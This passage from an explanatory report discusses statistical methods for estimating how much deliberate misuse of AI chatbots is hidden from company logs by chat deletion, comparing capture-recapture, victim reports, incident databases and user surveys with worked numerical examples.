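Selective deletion causes a worse problem. Suppose another 3,000 misusers delete everything, so that neither the review nor the scan can ever find them. The true total is 5,000, but the lists still contain 400 and 300 people with 60 in common. The estimate is therefore still 2,000 ± 400, a range far below the true total.

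More complex models allow for lists that depend on each other and for people who are less likely than others to appear on a list. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) presents one such model, and mentions that researchers have used several lists at once to estimate the number of victims of human trafficking and modern slavery. Adding lists doesn't help count people who can't appear on any of them, unless the model's assumptions make up for the missing data.

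One list that deletion doesn't affect would be enough to centre the estimate on the right number. Suppose victims' complaints identify 200 misusers, and that misusers who delete their chats are as likely to be identified as those who keep them. The complaints then cover 4% of the 5,000 misusers, so they should include 80 of the 2,000 who keep their chats. The review finds a fifth of those 2,000, or 400 people, who should include 16 of the 80. The estimate is 400 × 200 / 16, or 5,000. With such a small overlap, the margin of error would be more than 2,000.

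| Channel | Can deleting a chat hide someone from it? | Why it might still miss people who delete |
|---|---|---|
| Review of stored chats | Yes | They leave nothing to review |
| Live classifier | No | They may also word their requests more carefully |
| Victim reports | No | They may be better at avoiding identification |
| Seized phones and computers | Usually not, if other traces remain on the device | Police may catch fewer careful people |

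Victim reports and seized devices are the most promising sources because both begin outside the company. However, they lose that advantage if the police found the suspect through a tip from the company's review. They also cover only some kinds of misuse. A failed request for malware has no victim, and the victim of a phishing email rarely knows whether a chatbot wrote it. Comparing the lists also requires matching the people in the complaints to accounts, which raises privacy problems.

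### Counting victims and images

For some kinds of misuse, researchers can count the results without identifying who was responsible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in 10 countries in which 2.2% said someone had generated non-consensual intimate images of them. That figure does not depend on whether the person who made the images deleted a chat or used a model on a private computer.

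The 2.2% share of victims can't be converted into a share of users, because one person may target a whole class of schoolmates. Some victims also never find out, so the true share of victims could be higher.

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) counted 24,105 sexually explicit AI-made items depicting real people on the anonymous forum 4chan. They found that 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies of other sites. The count is good evidence about who the targets are on that forum. But it leaves out images that people kept or shared privately, and it can't be converted into a rate without a total number of generated images.

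### What incident databases can supply

Several public databases collect reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a careful way to calculate a rate by dividing the number of incidents by the amount of AI use, and its examples show why this works poorly for misuse.

In their framework, the numerator is the total harm in a period, and incident databases usually give only a lower limit for it. The denominator is exposure, meaning the opportunities for that harm to occur. Public data on exposure rarely exist, so the analyst combines partial sources such as user numbers and surveys. Under the framework, the analyst should give no answer if even experts can't narrow an estimate to within a factor of 100.

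Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had 4 million chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The rate of bad responses therefore fell from 60% to 33%, even though the number of them grew. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, had two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

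These estimates still depend on company data. The researchers started from OpenAI's 0.15% figure for suicidal planning and applied it to other companies' chatbots. If deleted chats made that figure too low, both totals would be too low by the same proportion. The harm rate wouldn't change, because it comes entirely from OpenAI's figures on how often its models responded well.

Deliberate misuse is harder to measure because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, attackers declare nothing and failed attacks go unreported. The researchers couldn't classify the trend for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or for deepfake scams. They could classify the trend for voice-clone fraud only by using a weak measure of exposure, the size of the wider population at risk rather than the number of people fraudsters had targeted.

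The cyberattack example shows that reports can leave out most failed attempts. In the data the researchers used, confirmed data breaches made up 87% of recorded incidents at large financial firms in one year and 96% the next. Attackers almost certainly don't succeed that often. The researchers think firms handle most failed attacks internally, so outsiders hear mainly about the ones that worked. A jailbreak that the model refuses is even less likely to be recorded in a database.

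A harm enters a database only if someone notices it, recognises AI's role, keeps a record and reports it, and the database then picks up the report and accepts it as relevant. If half of the remaining cases were lost at each of these six steps, fewer than 2% would be left. Deleting chats can also keep harms out of the database, because a victim or journalist may need the chat to show that AI was involved.

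Publicity also affects incident counts. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which covers failures of AI agents, warns that its counts reflect who publishes and do not estimate prevalence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that more public attention to AI leads to more reports, but routine incidents may get less coverage as people get used to them.

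Analysts can try to remove the effect of publicity on incident reports. The model in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses Google search trends to separate changes in risk from bursts of publicity, and corrects for the delay between an event and its report. But a real surge in misuse would also make people search for it, so the search-trend correction could remove part of the increase.

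A database can show that a kind of misuse happens and give a minimum number of cases. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms that are very common or too private to report.

### Comparing an outside figure with the logs

A survey would be most useful to a company if it asked people what happened to their chats. Suppose the example service surveys 2,000 random users, and 60 say they broke a particular rule in the past month. Of those, 36 say they deleted the chat or used a temporary one. The misuse deletion rate, d1, would be 60%, give or take 12 points. Dividing the retained misuse, 0.4% of all conversations, by the 40% of misuse that was not deleted gives a prevalence of 1%, with a range from about 0.8% to 1.4%.

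This assumes that people who delete their records misuse the service as often as people who don't, and are equally willing to admit it. If those who delete were half as likely to admit misuse, the true deletion rate would be 75% and the prevalence 1.6%.

Victim reports provide a check that doesn't depend on misusers' honesty. If complaints led the company to 50 accounts that had certainly been used for fraud, but it found the fraudulent chats for only 20 of them, that would again suggest that 60% of misuse is missing from the logs, at least for fraud that victims report.

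A survey may show more misuse than the logs do because users deleted records, but also because the survey defined misuse more broadly, some respondents answered at random, or the classifier missed cases. The company could test these explanations by looking separately at people who say they kept their chats. If their answers match the logs and the gap appears only among people who say they delete, deletion is the likely cause. If people who kept their chats also report far more misuse than the logs show, the cause is the classifier or the questions.

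A survey that finds less misuse than the logs is weak evidence that the logs overstate it, because only a tenth of the cheaters in the dice game admitted cheating when asked directly. Agreement between a survey and the logs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people careful enough to delete every chat may well deny the misuse in a survey or decline to take part.
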